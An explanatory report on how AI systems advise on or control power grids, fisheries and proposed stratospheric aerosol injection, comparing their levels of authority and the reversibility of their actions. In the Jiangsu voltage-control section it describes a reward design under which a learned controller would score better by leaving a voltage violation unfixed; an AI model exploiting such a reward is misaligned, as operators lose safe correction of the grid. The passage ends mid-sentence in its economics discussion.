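# How AI should handle irreversible decisions in power grids, fisheries and solar geoengineering

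## The three systems and the terms needed to discuss them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems advise on, and in some places control, electric power grids and marine fisheries, where a mistake may be permanent. A mistake could also be permanent in stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), a proposed method of cooling the Earth by putting reflective particles, or gases that form them, into the stratosphere. An action is irreversible, for practical purposes, if nobody can undo its effects soon enough, or at a low enough cost, to help the people affected. For example, a loss that would take three centuries to recover naturally is irreversible for everyone alive today.

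The three systems differ greatly in how much people know about running them. Engineers have run grids for more than a century, and they learn within seconds whether an action worked. Fishery managers learn over years, from surveys and catch records. No one has run a stratospheric aerosol injection programme large enough to cool the planet measurably.

### Power grids

Generation on a grid has to match consumption at every instant (Rolnick, Donti and colleagues, *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning*, 2019). Frequency, the number of cycles alternating current completes each second, shows how closely they match. It is normally 60 cycles a second (60 Hz) in the United States and 50 in Europe. When a power station fails, the other generators keep meeting demand by drawing energy from their spinning rotors, which slows them down and lowers the frequency. *Inertia and the Power Grid* (Denholm,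 Mai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a grid with 30 identical plants of 1,000 megawatts (MW) each. If one fails, each of the other 29 has to supply an extra 34 MW from its spinning mass. Frequency drops to about 59.7 Hz after one second, and after about two it reaches 59.5 Hz, the level at which circuit breakers start cutting off customers to save the rest of the system. Governors on the remaining plants have to start raising output before then, with no human involved.

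In power grids, power electronics and protective relays react in milliseconds. Operators act over the following seconds and minutes by sending signals to particular plants. Dispatch, which means deciding which plants, batteries and loads run at what level, is slower still. Course slides from Caltech (2025) put real-time dispatch 5 to 15 minutes ahead and generator scheduling 12 to 36 hours ahead.

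The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows how little time people can have to respond to a grid failure. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, begins its timeline at 12:32:57, when 355 MW of generation in Granada disconnected. By 12:33:17, another 1,655 MW had disconnected as high voltage tripped a cascade of plants. At 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the first loss, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco opened. Spain had shunt reactors, which lower voltage, and about 58% of their capacity was on line at 12:32. Staff had to switch on the rest by hand and did not have time. Automatic load shedding worked as designed but did not help, because it corrects a shortage of power and the problem was excess voltage. The panel found no single cause, but the sequence suggests that people were too slow to respond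 and that the automation, though fast enough, was designed for a different failure.

### Fisheries

Managers usually set a catch limit once a year. Scientists estimate the spawning stock (the total weight of fish mature enough to breed) and put the estimate into a harvest control rule, a formula that turns it into a permitted catch. In the north-east Atlantic the scientific adviser is the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES). ICES's *Advice on fishing opportunities* (2022) contains its standard rule for well-studied, long-lived stocks. When the spawning stock is at or above a trigger level, the fleet may fish at the rate that gives the highest long-run yield. Below the trigger, the rate shrinks in proportion:

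permitted rate = best long-run rate × (spawning stock ÷ trigger level)

There is also a lower danger limit, below which the stock may fail to replace itself. If the stock would not recover above that limit by the end of the year in question even without fishing, ICES advises a catch of zero.

Under this rule, catch falls faster than the stock once the stock is below its trigger level. Catch is roughly the rate times the stock, so a stock at half its trigger level gets half the rate and only about a quarter of the catch. Catch advice can change greatly from one year to the next. *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles* (Jonassen, 2026) reported that ICES recommended just under 352,000 tonnes of mackerel for 2027, against just over 174,000 the year before, because the spawning stock had risen above the precautionary limit.

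European Union ministers then weigh the scientists' figure against social and economic considerations. In October 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU raises crucial Baltic fishing quotas but keeps cod limits strict* (2026), they raised the central Baltic herring limit by 71% but kept it below the scientific recommendation. American law separates the steps more formally. According to NOAA Fisheries' *Setting an Annual Catch Limit*, a regional council calculates the catch above which overfishing is likely, a scientific committee reduces that figure to allow for scientific uncertainty, and the council sets a limit no higher than the reduced figure. The council may then aim for a lower catch, because it cannot control the fleet exactly.

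Fisheries managers work with old data. In an ICES example, they regulate fishing in 2021 using an assessment made in 2020 with data up to 2019. Natural changes in a stock can also exceed the effect of fishing from one year to the next, so managers may need several years to tell whether a decline came from a bad rule or from natural variation.

### Stratospheric aerosol injection

Stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) would imitate large volcanic eruptions. Sulphur dioxide that reaches the stratosphere turns into fine sulphate particles, which scatter some sunlight back to space. *The Engineering of Climate Engineering* (MacMartin and Kravitz, 2019) explains that rain removes such particles within weeks near the ground, but that they can last for several years in the stratosphere. The 1991 eruption of Pinatubo put more than 30 million tonnes of sulphate into the stratosphere and temporarily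 lowered global temperature by roughly 0.5 °C, according to *Geoengineering* (MacMartin, Kravitz and Keith, 2014). Aircraft would have to keep replenishing the layer. If the programme led governments to delay cutting emissions, the world could need it for centuries.

Someone would also have to choose how much to inject, at what latitude and altitude, and in which season. Injecting particles in only one hemisphere would shift tropical rainfall, while injecting them at the equator would cool the tropics more than the poles. None of these choices would do much to reduce ocean acidification, and sulphate also has side effects, including warming the stratosphere and damaging ozone. The particle layer takes about a year to adjust to a new injection rate, and the surface temperature takes years to decades. The simulated controllers that MacMartin and Kravitz review therefore change the injection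 once a year. A decision about SAI would unfold over months at the quickest.

### How much authority the AI has

"AI" may mean a demand forecast on an operator's screen or a program that opens and closes switches. What matters first for safety is how much the system may do without asking, and there are four levels:

1. An advisory system produces a forecast or a recommendation. A person decides what to do with it.
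2. An approval system prepares a particular action and carries it out once a person agrees.
3. A bounded system acts alone, inside limits that people have fixed.
4. A goal-setting system chooses what to aim for as well as how to get there.

Older automation without AI also fits on this scale. The ICES rule is advisory. According to EEPower's *Frequency Control in a Power System*, the first response to a change in grid frequency is automatic, which makes it a bounded system, but the last stage, restoring the reserves, runs only at the grid operator's request.

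Designers can reach the goal-setting level without meaning to. In simulations of SAI, a person sets the target temperature and the controller calculates the injection. MacMartin and Kravitz note that far more climate variables matter to people than any injection scheme could steer independently. Some outcomes will therefore miss their targets whatever the controller does. If the instruction is only to "minimise climate damage", the program has to choose goals itself by deciding how much one region's rainfall counts against another's heat.

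### Policies, feedback and emulators

A controller is the rule or program that turns measurements into actions. Its policy maps each state of the system to an action. Cavraro (2024) defines the term similarly in *Advocating Feedback Control for Human-Earth System Applications*. The ICES rule is a policy that fits on one line. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to earn a high score by trial and error, usually in simulation. This can produce a policy with millions of parameters that no one can read.

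Feedforward means acting on a prediction of what the system will need. Feedback means correcting the action according to the measured result. A driver uses feedforward when setting the throttle from a map of the hills, and feedback when adjusting it by the speedometer. MacMartin and Kravitz describe a test in which researchers used one climate model to calculate how much sunlight to block to hold global temperature steady, then tried the plan in a second model not used to design it. The fixed plan drifted off target, but a version that adjusted itself each year stayed on target and tolerated errors of 50% in the assumed strength of the cooling.

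That result strongly supports feedback, although both worlds in the test were simulations. But temperature varies naturally from year to year, and a controller that reacts to each fluctuation can make the fluctuations larger. MacMartin, Kravitz and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamics of the Coupled Human-Climate System Resulting from Closed-Loop Control*, found that any delay, whether for averaging out the noise or for making a decision, worsens this problem, and that a controller that corrects too quickly can cause oscillations. This limits how fast an SAI programme could respond to its own mistakes.

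Designing a policy takes many simulated runs, and a full climate model is too slow for that. Researchers instead fit an emulator, a fast model, such as a neural network, that imitates the full one. An emulator reproduces the full model's errors and adds its own.

### A one-box climate model

The simplest useful stand-in for the climate treats the whole planet as one box of heat:

C dT/dt = F − λT − u

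Here T is the warming in degrees above the pre-industrial level. F is the greenhouse forcing, the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap, in watts per square metre, and u is the cooling that SAI applies, in the same units. λT is the additional heat the planet radiates to space as it warms, and C is the heat needed to warm the box by one degree. In control engineering terms, which *Climate Science and Control Engineering* (Elsherif and Taha, 2025) applies to climate models, F is a disturbance, u an input and T an output.

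The round, illustrative values used here are C = 8 W yr m⁻² K⁻¹, λ = 1.2 W m⁻² K⁻¹ and F = 3.7 W m⁻². Doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of about F. MacMartin, Kravitz and Keith obtained this λ by fitting a somewhat more detailed equation, in which a thin surface layer loses heat to a deep ocean, to a single climate model. The single box has no deep ocean, so C crudely compensates with the heat capacity of about 60 metres of water.

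With no SAI, warming settles where the right-hand side is zero, at F/λ = 3.7/1.2, or about 3.1 °C. It gets 63% of the way there in C/λ, or 6.7 years. The box model settles too soon because the real ocean goes on absorbing heat for centuries. The model also leaves out rainfall, regional differences and ozone, and it assumes that u takes effect immediately.

It is still good enough to show the effect of a wrong λ. Suppose the planners want to hold warming at 1.5 °C and assume that λ is 1.2. Feedforward then gives u = 3.7 − 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.9 W m⁻². If the true λ is 0.8 and u stays at 1.9, warming rises slowly from 1.5 °C towards (3.7 − 1.9)/0.8 = 2.25 °C. A feedback controller would detect the excess and raise u until it reached 2.5 W m⁻², which brings warming back to 1.5 °C. Detection takes time, though, because the uncorrected excess is only about 0.3 °C after five years, and natural variability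 would hide part of that.

### Risk, ambiguity and the single copy

Uncertainty about whether λ is 1.2 or 0.8 would be risk if someone could justify a probability for each value, as with dice. Under ambiguity, no single set of probabilities is justified. MacMartin, Kravitz and Keith compared 24 climate models after a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide and found that long-run warming varied by more than a factor of two. The share of models that give an answer should not be treated as its probability, because the models are not independent samples and can share a mistake.

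Most real problems mix risk and ambiguity. The failure of one power plant is close to pure risk, because operators have long records of such failures. They had no such record for the Iberian blackout, which was the first of its kind in Europe. ICES aims to keep a stock above its danger limit with at least 95% probability, but its models typically assume that whatever they leave out will stay constant or vary around its historical average. ICES trusts the resulting reference points for only 5 to 10 years. Ambiguity is greatest for SAI. Volcanoes inject sulphur in a single pulse, whereas SAI would inject it continuously. New sulphur would then collect on existing particles, which would grow, scatter light less efficiently and fall out sooner. Nobody can fully check the models of that growth before deployment. MacMartin and Kravitz write that researchers are unsure even whether rainfall in a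 given region would increase or decrease.

The controller must therefore act on a model it cannot fully test, in a system that has only one copy. A news article about early feedback experiments, *Scientists develop feedback technique to manage uncertainties in solar geoengineering* (2014), opens by remarking that "there is no climate reset button", whereas climate models allow do-overs. An SAI trial large enough to measure the climate's response would carry risks similar to those of deployment. Grids and fisheries are easier to test, since engineers can test equipment piece by piece and managers can learn from other stocks. Even so, nobody can rehearse a collapse of the actual Iberian grid or mackerel stock. Feedback is the usual way to compensate for an uncertain model, but it works only if the error shows up in the measurements while the damage can still be reversed.

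## What AI systems do today in grids, fisheries and geoengineering research

Nearly all the AI now used in these fields is advisory. Grid operators use it to review maintenance requests and look up procedures, and fisheries agencies use it to count fish in video. Researchers who study stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) want it as a substitute for a full climate model that needs less computing power. The exceptions are in China, where grid companies have tested reinforcement learning programs that send commands to equipment. Published accounts don't make clear whether a person approves those commands first.

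### Outage review in California

A company that wants to take a power plant or transmission line out of service for repairs has to ask the grid operator first. The operator checks that the grid can operate without the equipment, given everything else that will be out that day. The California Independent System Operator (California ISO) does this for most of California and, as reliability coordinator, for much of the western United States.

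California ISO's review of 2025 describes a pilot that applied large language models to requests for planned maintenance, run that year with the software company Open Access Technology International (OATI). According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, OATI built a set of agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a task in several steps. One agent extracts keywords from a request's free-text notes and flags discrepancies. Another searches past outages for similar equipment, locations and procedures, and a report-writing agent combines the results into a nightly summary. In July 2025 operators were testing the agents one at a time so they could catch an invented answer before other steps relied on it.

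By mid-2026 the California ISO was using the agents every day. The figures here come from the vendor, OATI, whose *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026) reports on a conference panel where the ISO presented its results. ISO staff receive more than 500 new requests for generation outages and 200 for transmission outages every day, and reviewing them takes about 40 hours of work. Each night the agents review more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes, checking the modelling and the market impact and comparing each request with past ones. Staff see the evidence behind each recommendation and make the final decision.

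Forty hours spread over 700 requests is about three and a half minutes each, while the agents take about one second. Latitude Media reported that time was the first metric the California ISO chose, and that in July 2025 it was still working out how long a review took without the software. For safety, speed matters less than how often the agents pass a request they should have flagged. Khuhro gives no miss rate. Asked about missed events, the panel recommended comparing the output with classical methods, validating each use separately, and keeping a person as the second line of defence. Reviewers can catch missed requests only if they keep checking the ones the software did not flag.

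### Britain's Volta programme

Generators in Great Britain decide for themselves when to run. The National Energy System Operator (NESO) then pays some to produce more and others to produce less, until supply matches demand and no transmission line is overloaded. Much of the wind power is in Scotland and the North Sea, while most of the demand is in southern England, so on windy days NESO must make many of these adjustments at short notice. NESO's Volta programme is meant to bring AI into this work.

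The best-known part is the Grand Optimiser, a project with Tapestry, an energy group inside Alphabet's innovation lab. Latief (2025), in *UK's NESO partners with Alphabet's Tapestry on Grand Optimiser project*, reported the partnership in September 2025. NESO's *The Volta programme* lists four planned deliverables, none of which dispatches a power plant: a design for how several optimising programs should interact, a system architecture, a development roadmap and a mock-up of the interface.

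Two smaller Volta projects had more specific aims. One was to investigate whether AI could recommend and test schedules for generating units. Staff schedule the units through a largely manual process of 47 steps, from a day ahead to four hours ahead, according to NESO's *Volta* registration document for the scheduling adviser. NESO budgeted £1 million for the project, which was due to run from May 2025 to February 2026.

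The other project, costing £1.6 million, was to build a better real-time predictor of demand. NESO's *Volta* page on the predictor mentions savings of around £43 million. This figure assumes that the predictor reduces the error by 50 MW in every one of the year's 8,760 hours and that each megawatt-hour saves £100, which comes to £43.8 million. Nobody had yet shown that the predictor would reduce the error by that much.

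*System Security in the Era of Renewables and Balancing* (Woodhouse, 2026) presents the planned architecture for Volta. Machine learning models would forecast demand, generation and the state of the network. A series of optimisers would then plan across linked periods, because a battery that discharges at noon has less energy left for six in the evening. The diagram includes both decision support for operators and control signals, so the finished system could only advise operators or could also control equipment. NESO's *Digitalisation Strategy and Action Plan* (2026) lists a "Safe Path to Automation" among the outcomes NESO wants by 2031. For now, Volta is best classed as advisory, and most of it is still only planned.

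### American laboratory projects

The National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government laboratory, is developing eGridGPT, a language model system for control rooms. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents the system's alarm tool, which runs on the utility's own computers. The tool works on alarms from SCADA, the system that collects measurements from the grid and carries commands back to it. A serious fault can set off many alarms at once, and the tool gives advice meant to help operators make sense of them.

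Choi acknowledged several obstacles. A language model produces probable answers, which may not obey the physical laws that govern the grid. Extreme cases may be missing from its training data, and confidentiality agreements prevent developers from getting much of the relevant data. Choi gave no performance figures for the tool. At the panel that Khuhro described, staff at Pacific Northwest, another government laboratory, reported that language models invented data categories and sometimes failed to follow instructions. They propose having agents call conventional power-flow programs, which calculate how electricity will divide among the lines, instead of relying on the model to work out the physics.

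The Genesis Mission, the US Department of Energy's programme for AI in science, is paying for more such tools. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) describes funding for grid operations, real-time operator support and faster interconnection studies, which determine whether the grid can accept a new plant or a large new customer. One grant went to a team led by Arizona State University. *ASU awarded DOE Genesis Mission grant for electrical grid reliability research* (ASU News, 2026) describes the team's project as a scenario-planning tool. Such a tool is advisory and does not directly control grid equipment. Both accounts date from July 2026, when the projects had funding but no results.

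### Closed-loop control in China

A closed-loop system applies feedback without waiting for a person. Grids have used conventional closed-loop systems for decades, but a learned policy in the loop would be new. Automatic voltage control already runs in France, Italy and China, with local regulators that respond in seconds and wider coordination over minutes or hours.

The best-documented attempt is from Jiangsu province. In *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation*, Diao, Shi and colleagues (2020) trained a program to control voltage on the high-voltage grid around the city of Zhangjiagang, which has 45 substations, five power plants and about 100 lines. Every five minutes the program receives a snapshot of voltages and power flows and, in less than 20 milliseconds, proposes a voltage setting for each plant. The settings are meant to keep every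 voltage between 0.97 and 1.07 times its nominal value and every line within its rating, while reducing the energy lost in transmission.

In training, a simulator applied each proposed setting and returned a score. A setting that broke a voltage or line limit scored below zero, in proportion to the size of the violation. A setting within the limits scored more than 50 points if it cut losses and minus 100 if it raised them by 2% or more. A slight voltage violation therefore scored only a little below zero, so if the only setting that fixed it raised losses by 2% or more, the program would score better by leaving the violation alone. This is a flaw, because an engineer would usually accept the higher losses to fix the violation.

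The team installed a prototype in the provincial control centre in November 2019 and collected 7,249 snapshots over the next six weeks. The program gave valid controls for 99.41% of them and cut losses by an average of 3.64%. Of the 1,019 snapshots that began with a voltage violation, it fully corrected 1,014 and improved the other five.

There are two reasons for caution about these numbers. First, the team added two further copies of the snapshots and shuffled them before dividing the data into a training set and a test set. If all three copies went into one pool, about 96% of the test snapshots also appeared in the training set, so the test is a poor measure of performance in unfamiliar conditions. Second, a program that acts every five minutes acts 288 times a day, so 0.59% invalid controls means one or two a day. An operator could tolerate that only if something reliably blocked the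 invalid commands before they reached a power plant.

Diao and colleagues describe their evaluation as numerical simulation on real grid snapshots. They mention closed-loop use only as a pilot then under way, in which the program would switch capacitors and reactors in one small zone. The published results therefore show that the program computes good settings in a control room, but they do not establish that it ran the grid, which is the important question for its level of authority. *Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems*, a later paper (2025) on a very similar system in East China, is clearer about one safeguard. In its design, a power-flow program checks each action against the current state of the grid before a person or machine carries it out.

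A more recent case comes closer to control without approval. Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) describes a pilot in Xinchang County. On 12 June 2026, solar output there rose so high that power began to flow backwards from the local network to the main grid. A reinforcement learning agent issued commands that halted hydropower units and automatically changed how two 35-kilovolt and three 10-kilovolt lines were operating, and the reverse flow stopped.

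The words "instantly" and "automatically" in that account suggest that nobody approved the commands, but Xinhua does not say so. A dispatcher may have confirmed them, or the agent may have been free to act only within a list of permitted switching operations. Most likely, the agent operated within limits like these. Xinhua also reports that local use of renewable energy rose by about 32% from the year before. The agent may account for only part of that increase, because new solar panels or better weather could also have contributed, and there was no comparison area without the agent.

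Other Chinese systems with ambitious names leave more decisions to people. State Grid's company in Jiaxing calls its Qihang program a "virtual chief dispatcher". According to China Daily (2025), Qihang detects anomalies, makes automated phone calls, prepares operation tickets at one click and sends out work orders. When a line tripped after a typhoon in July 2025, a human dispatcher handled the fault with Qihang's help. The company reports that a trial cut the time dispatchers spent looking for information by 30% and made critical operations over 40% more efficient, but it doesn't explain how it measured efficiency. Qihang is mainly advisory, though it works at the approval level when it prepares a ticket for a dispatcher to issue. It probably sends some routine messages by itself.

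Western research gives little reason to think that learned controllers are ready for wider authority. *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (2024), written with staff of New England's grid operator, tested such a controller on two standard test grids and a detailed model of the New England system. It found specific performance bottlenecks and called real-world use "underexplored". *RL2Grid* (2025), a set of standard test problems that researchers built with French, British and German grid operators, similarly found that existing methods struggle with the grid's complex dynamics, random disturbances and hard physical limits. Both studies used simulations, as does most of the Chinese evidence, so they cannot rule out that State Grid's engineers have solved such problems without publishing the solutions.

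### Counting fish and setting quotas

Fisheries agencies use AI mainly to extract data from images and video. NOAA Fisheries supported the development of VIAME, an open-source toolkit that helps scientists find, identify and count animals in underwater video. Some fishing vessels carry cameras that record the catch, and people on shore review the footage to check what the crew kept and what it threw back. Agencies and their contractors have been developing image recognition to pick out the parts worth watching. The non-profit Global Fishing Watch uses machine learning to infer which ships are fishing, and where, from their position signals.

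No AI sets the quota in the European or American procedures described earlier. A program that counts fish is advisory and several steps away from the decision.

Image software can still affect the decision a good deal. Below the trigger level in the ICES rule, an error in the stock estimate affects the advised catch twice, through the fishing rate and through the stock size. Suppose the software overcounts by 10% and the full error reaches the stock estimate. The advised catch would then be about 21% too high (1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21) for a stock that is already low. In practice, an assessment combines several surveys with catch records and fish ages, so an error in one source would usually have a smaller effect on the estimate.

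Random errors, such as missing some fish and double-counting others, largely cancel over thousands of images, but more images will not help if the software regularly mistakes a scarce species for a common one that looks similar. That bias may recur every year without showing up as a change in the trend. Fishery managers do have more time than grid operators to check the software's output. Because the limit is set once a year, staff can recount a sample of images by hand before anyone relies on the total.

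### Research tools for stratospheric aerosol injection

There is no stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) deployment for AI to control. Existing AI tools, and those researchers are building, estimate what a deployment might do.

Reflective, a non-profit that supports SAI research, has put a simulator online that anyone can use. The user chooses an emissions scenario, a start date and a global temperature limit (1.5 °C by default). Reflective's *The Simulator* explains that the program calculates how much sulphur dioxide to inject each year, assuming injection at four latitudes and a controller that adjusts the amounts to keep the cooling fairly even across the globe. The program also gives rough estimates of the cost and the number of aircraft. It takes seconds to run a scenario that may take a full climate model weeks on a supercomputer.

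The speed comes from an emulator and a method called pattern scaling. The emulator calculates global mean temperature. The program then estimates each region's change from the global one:

regional change ≈ regional pattern × global temperature change

If full climate simulations show a region warming by 1.4 °C for each degree of global warming, the program multiplies global warming by 1.4 to estimate the region's warming. This is much simpler than a neural network and easy to check. Its accuracy depends on a region's response staying proportional to the global average, which might not hold, especially for rainfall. Reflective also warns that the underlying simulations leave out some feedbacks and sources of uncertainty.

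The uncertainty bands on the simulator's charts show the spread among three variants of one climate model. Different models disagree much more widely, so a narrow band should not reassure a policymaker much. Reflective presents the results as a way to explore trade-offs, not as predictions, which is fair.

Two university projects would use neural networks. In one, the University of Chicago's *AI Emulator for Climate Engineering*, researchers plan to work with Argonne National Laboratory to train an emulator on the output of E3SM, the US Energy Department's climate model. They want to study how stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) and similar methods would change extreme weather. Extremes are rare, so estimating them takes many simulated years, which a fast emulator could produce with less computing. But its training data will also contain few extremes. The researchers plan to test whether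 the emulator reproduces them and whether it can interpolate between its training scenarios. Successful interpolation would not show that it works for scenarios outside that range, such as a much larger injection.

The Edinburgh project would study whether such a model can be trusted. In *AI for Safe Climate Cooling*, Roesch, Bommer and colleagues (2026) propose to adapt NeuralGCM, an atmospheric model that combines physical equations with machine learning, and then apply explainable AI, a group of methods for finding which inputs drive a model's output. If a model predicts less rain in a region, an expert could examine whether the prediction rests on a plausible physical mechanism or on a coincidence in the training data. Neither this project nor the Chicago project has produced results yet. Researchers have also applied reinforcement learning to SAI, but only in simulation.

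The field around these tools is growing. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports that more than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik in October 2026 for a three-day summit on intervening in the climate. A few years earlier, hundreds of researchers had signed an agreement calling for an end to public funding of solar geoengineering research. According to Heatmap News, attendees were still deeply divided over money, governance and deployment.

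Private and public funders have begun to put money into solar geoengineering. Stardust, an Israeli-American company developing its own reflective particle, raised $60 million in October 2025 in a round led by the investment firm Lowercarbon Capital. Earlier that year, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed about £57 million to research on cooling the climate, including some small outdoor experiments. Private investors generally expect a return, and Stardust's obvious customer would be a government that decides to deploy. The company therefore has a commercial interest in deployment that a university modelling group does not have, which is a reason to want independent tests of any model or controller it might offer.

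### The systems compared

The table gives the highest level of authority that the published evidence supports for each system. The third column covers only the system's direct action, because a temporary action may still cause permanent harm.

| System | Level of authority | Can people undo its actions? | Evidence of performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| California ISO outage agents | Advisory | Yes: staff can reject a recommendation, though a blackout after a bad approval would be permanent for those it harmed | Over 500 requests in under eight minutes a night; no published miss rate |
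| Volta (Britain) | Advisory, mostly at the design stage | No direct action on the grid | Projected savings only |
| eGridGPT | Advisory | No direct action on the grid | No published figures |
| Genesis Mission grid projects | Advisory, as planned | No direct action on the grid | None yet |
| Qihang (Jiaxing) | Advisory, with some approval-level functions | Mostly: a dispatcher can correct a ticket before issuing it | Company reports 30% less time spent finding information |
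| Jiangsu voltage control | Advisory in the published results; a bounded pilot was under way in 2020 | Usually: settings can change again within five minutes, unless equipment has already tripped | 99.41% valid controls on recorded snapshots; a weak test of unfamiliar conditions |
| Xinchang dispatch agent | Probably bounded | Usually: operators can restart hydropower units and switch lines back | One reported success; no comparison area |
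| Image analysis in fisheries | Advisory | Yes, until fleets catch fish under a quota based on a wrong count | Varies with species and image quality |
| Reflective's simulator | Advisory | No physical action | Checked against full climate models, not against a real deployment |
| Chicago and Edinburgh SAI models | Advisory, as planned | No physical action | None yet |

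## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

A grid operator can reverse a switching command in minutes. But if the command caused a blackout, reversing it does not undo the harm to a patient whose ventilator stopped. For each action an AI system may take, a designer therefore needs to ask how long people would need to undo it, what that would cost, who would bear the cost, and what would still be different afterwards.

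### Five actions classified

The times below are rough, and the last column gives the worst plausible result, not the usual one.

| Action | Time to reverse | Cost of reversing | Who bears it | What may remain changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching order on a grid | Minutes; hours or more if a cascade follows | Almost nothing; a full restart after a cascade | The operator, or every customer after a cascade | Damaged equipment, deaths in a blackout |
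| Load shedding | Minutes to hours | Lost production, spoiled goods | The customers cut off | Harm to people who depend on electrical medical equipment |
| Annual catch quota | A year to change the number; years to decades to rebuild the stock | Catch forgone during rebuilding | Crews, processors and fishing towns | A stock that does not recover |
| First SAI flight | A year or more for the particles to fall out | Almost nothing physically | The government or company responsible | A political precedent |
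| A decade of SAI | Years for the particles; decades or longer for the effects | A slow phase-out, or rapid warming | People everywhere, most of whom had no say | Altered ecosystems, and extra carbon dioxide if governments delayed cuts |

Whether an action can be undone depends on the state of the system as well as on the action. Opening a line is easy to reverse when the neighbouring lines have spare capacity, but during the Iberian blackout no one had time to reverse anything. A designer should therefore label each action in a given state, such as "open this line while its neighbours are below half load", rather than the action alone.

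Estimates of how long an action takes to reverse must also include the time it takes to notice the problem. Because fishery managers work with old data, a bad quota can stay in force for several seasons before anyone sees its effect. Repetition can also make an action harder to undo. Managers can correct one slightly excessive quota the following year, but ten in a row may leave a stock in the condition of Newfoundland's northern cod after its collapse.

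The first SAI flight would have almost no physical effect. If cooling is proportional to the sulphate added, Pinatubo's effect implies that a flight adding 10 tonnes would cool the planet by less than a millionth of a degree. But the flight might set a lasting precedent, because other governments could cite it to justify their own. A classification based only on physical effects would leave out the precedent and put the flight among the safest actions in the table.

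A program's score also needs to include harm to everyone its actions affect. Load shedding protects the whole grid by cutting off power to some customers. If the score includes only the operator's costs, the program will treat shedding as nearly harmless.

### The value of keeping a choice open

In the 1970s, economists worked out what it is worth to avoid an irreversible step while information is still coming in. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry in the same year, gave the original formulations. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, present a simple version. A planner can develop a piece of wild land now or later. Development is permanent, and its later benefits are uncertain. Option value, which many economists call quasi-option value, is the gain from being able to learn about those benefits before deciding,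 provided the planner has not already developed the land:

option value = value of waiting with learning − value of waiting without learning

In an example with invented numbers, an irreversible action yields 3 immediately. Later it yields another 10 with probability 0.6, or loses 12 with probability 0.4. Someone who waits gives up the 3 but can take the gamble later, or decline it and get nothing.

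- Acting now is worth 3 + 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 4.2.
- Waiting and then learning the truth is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the planner acts only if the news is good.
- Waiting without learning is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2.

Information is therefore worth 6 − 1.2 = 4.8 to someone who waits. A planner who ignored the chance of learning would compare 4.2 with 1.2 and act at once, while one who expected to learn would compare 4.2 with 6 and wait.

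The study is worth 1.8 to the planner, not 4.8, because without it the planner would act now and expect 4.2. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish option value, which assumes that the planner has kept the choice open, from the unconditional value of information. In their all-or-nothing model, option value is never the smaller of the two. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, adds that some of the conclusions need modifying when development can take any level between none and full. The amount of SAI injected each year can also vary in this way.

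The case for waiting also depends on how accurate the information is. Suppose the study gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever answer is true. Waiting and following its advice is then worth 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 4.8 = 3.84, which is less than the 4.2 from acting now. Waiting is worth more only if the study's accuracy is above about 83%, so an emulator with an unknown error rate may not justify a delay.

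The example also shows why the classification should include the cost of reversal. If the planner could act now, learn the truth, and pay a fee to cancel the action before the loss of 12, acting would be worth 9 minus 0.4 times the fee. That is better than waiting whenever the fee is below 7.5, so an action can be worth trying even if undoing it isn't free.

Fisher and Hanemann also estimated an option value for a partly real case, a wild relative of maize that botanists found in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. The plant is perennial and immune to several major maize viruses, and breeders might have used it to make a cheaper crop. Developing the land would have destroyed the plant. The calculation assumed a 25% chance that preservation would bring any benefit. Expected future benefits were $3.111 billion from development and $0.763 billion from preservation, yet the option value was $0.328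 billion. Development was therefore justified only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount. Because the probabilities were assumed, the result illustrates the method and is not a reliable price for the land.

Waiting has option value only if useful information will arrive in time even if the action is not taken. An OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis lists the opportunity to learn as a necessary element, along with uncertainty and irreversibility. Fisheries often meet this condition because there will be another survey next year whatever the quota is. A grid operator has no time to learn anything useful during a cascading failure. Stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) meets the condition only in part. Laboratory work and better models can answer some questions without deployment, but researchers would learn little about how particles grow under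 continuous injection just by waiting.

### When waiting does permanent damage

In the example so far, the only loss from waiting is the early payment of 3. If delay also causes a permanent loss of 2.5, waiting and learning the truth is worth 6 − 2.5 = 3.5, so acting now, which is worth 4.2, is better. Any permanent loss above 1.8 reverses the decision.

Delay can cause irreversible losses in all three systems. An operator who delays load shedding to get a better diagnosis may lose the whole grid. Fishery managers who wait for another survey before closing a fishery may find too few adults left to rebuild the stock. Delaying stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) could allow further warming that destroys coral reefs or commits an ice sheet to melting. "When in doubt, do nothing" is therefore a poor general instruction for an AI system.

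Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, analysed two kinds of irreversibility in pollution control. Cutting emissions imposes sunk costs, such as scrubbers that a power company can't resell, which favour waiting. Pollution can also do permanent damage, which favours acting early. In his model, the policy's costs are entirely sunk and the damage per unit of pollution changes randomly over time. The policy should begin when damage reaches the ordinary cost-benefit threshold multiplied by n/(n − 1), where n is a number above 1 that falls as uncertainty grows. With a discount rate of 4% a year, no trend in damage and volatility of 20% a year, n is 2, so damage must reach twice the ordinary threshold. But the ordinary threshold is lower for longer-lasting pollutants. At the same discount rate, it is half as high for a pollutant that never decays as for one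 that decays at 4% a year.

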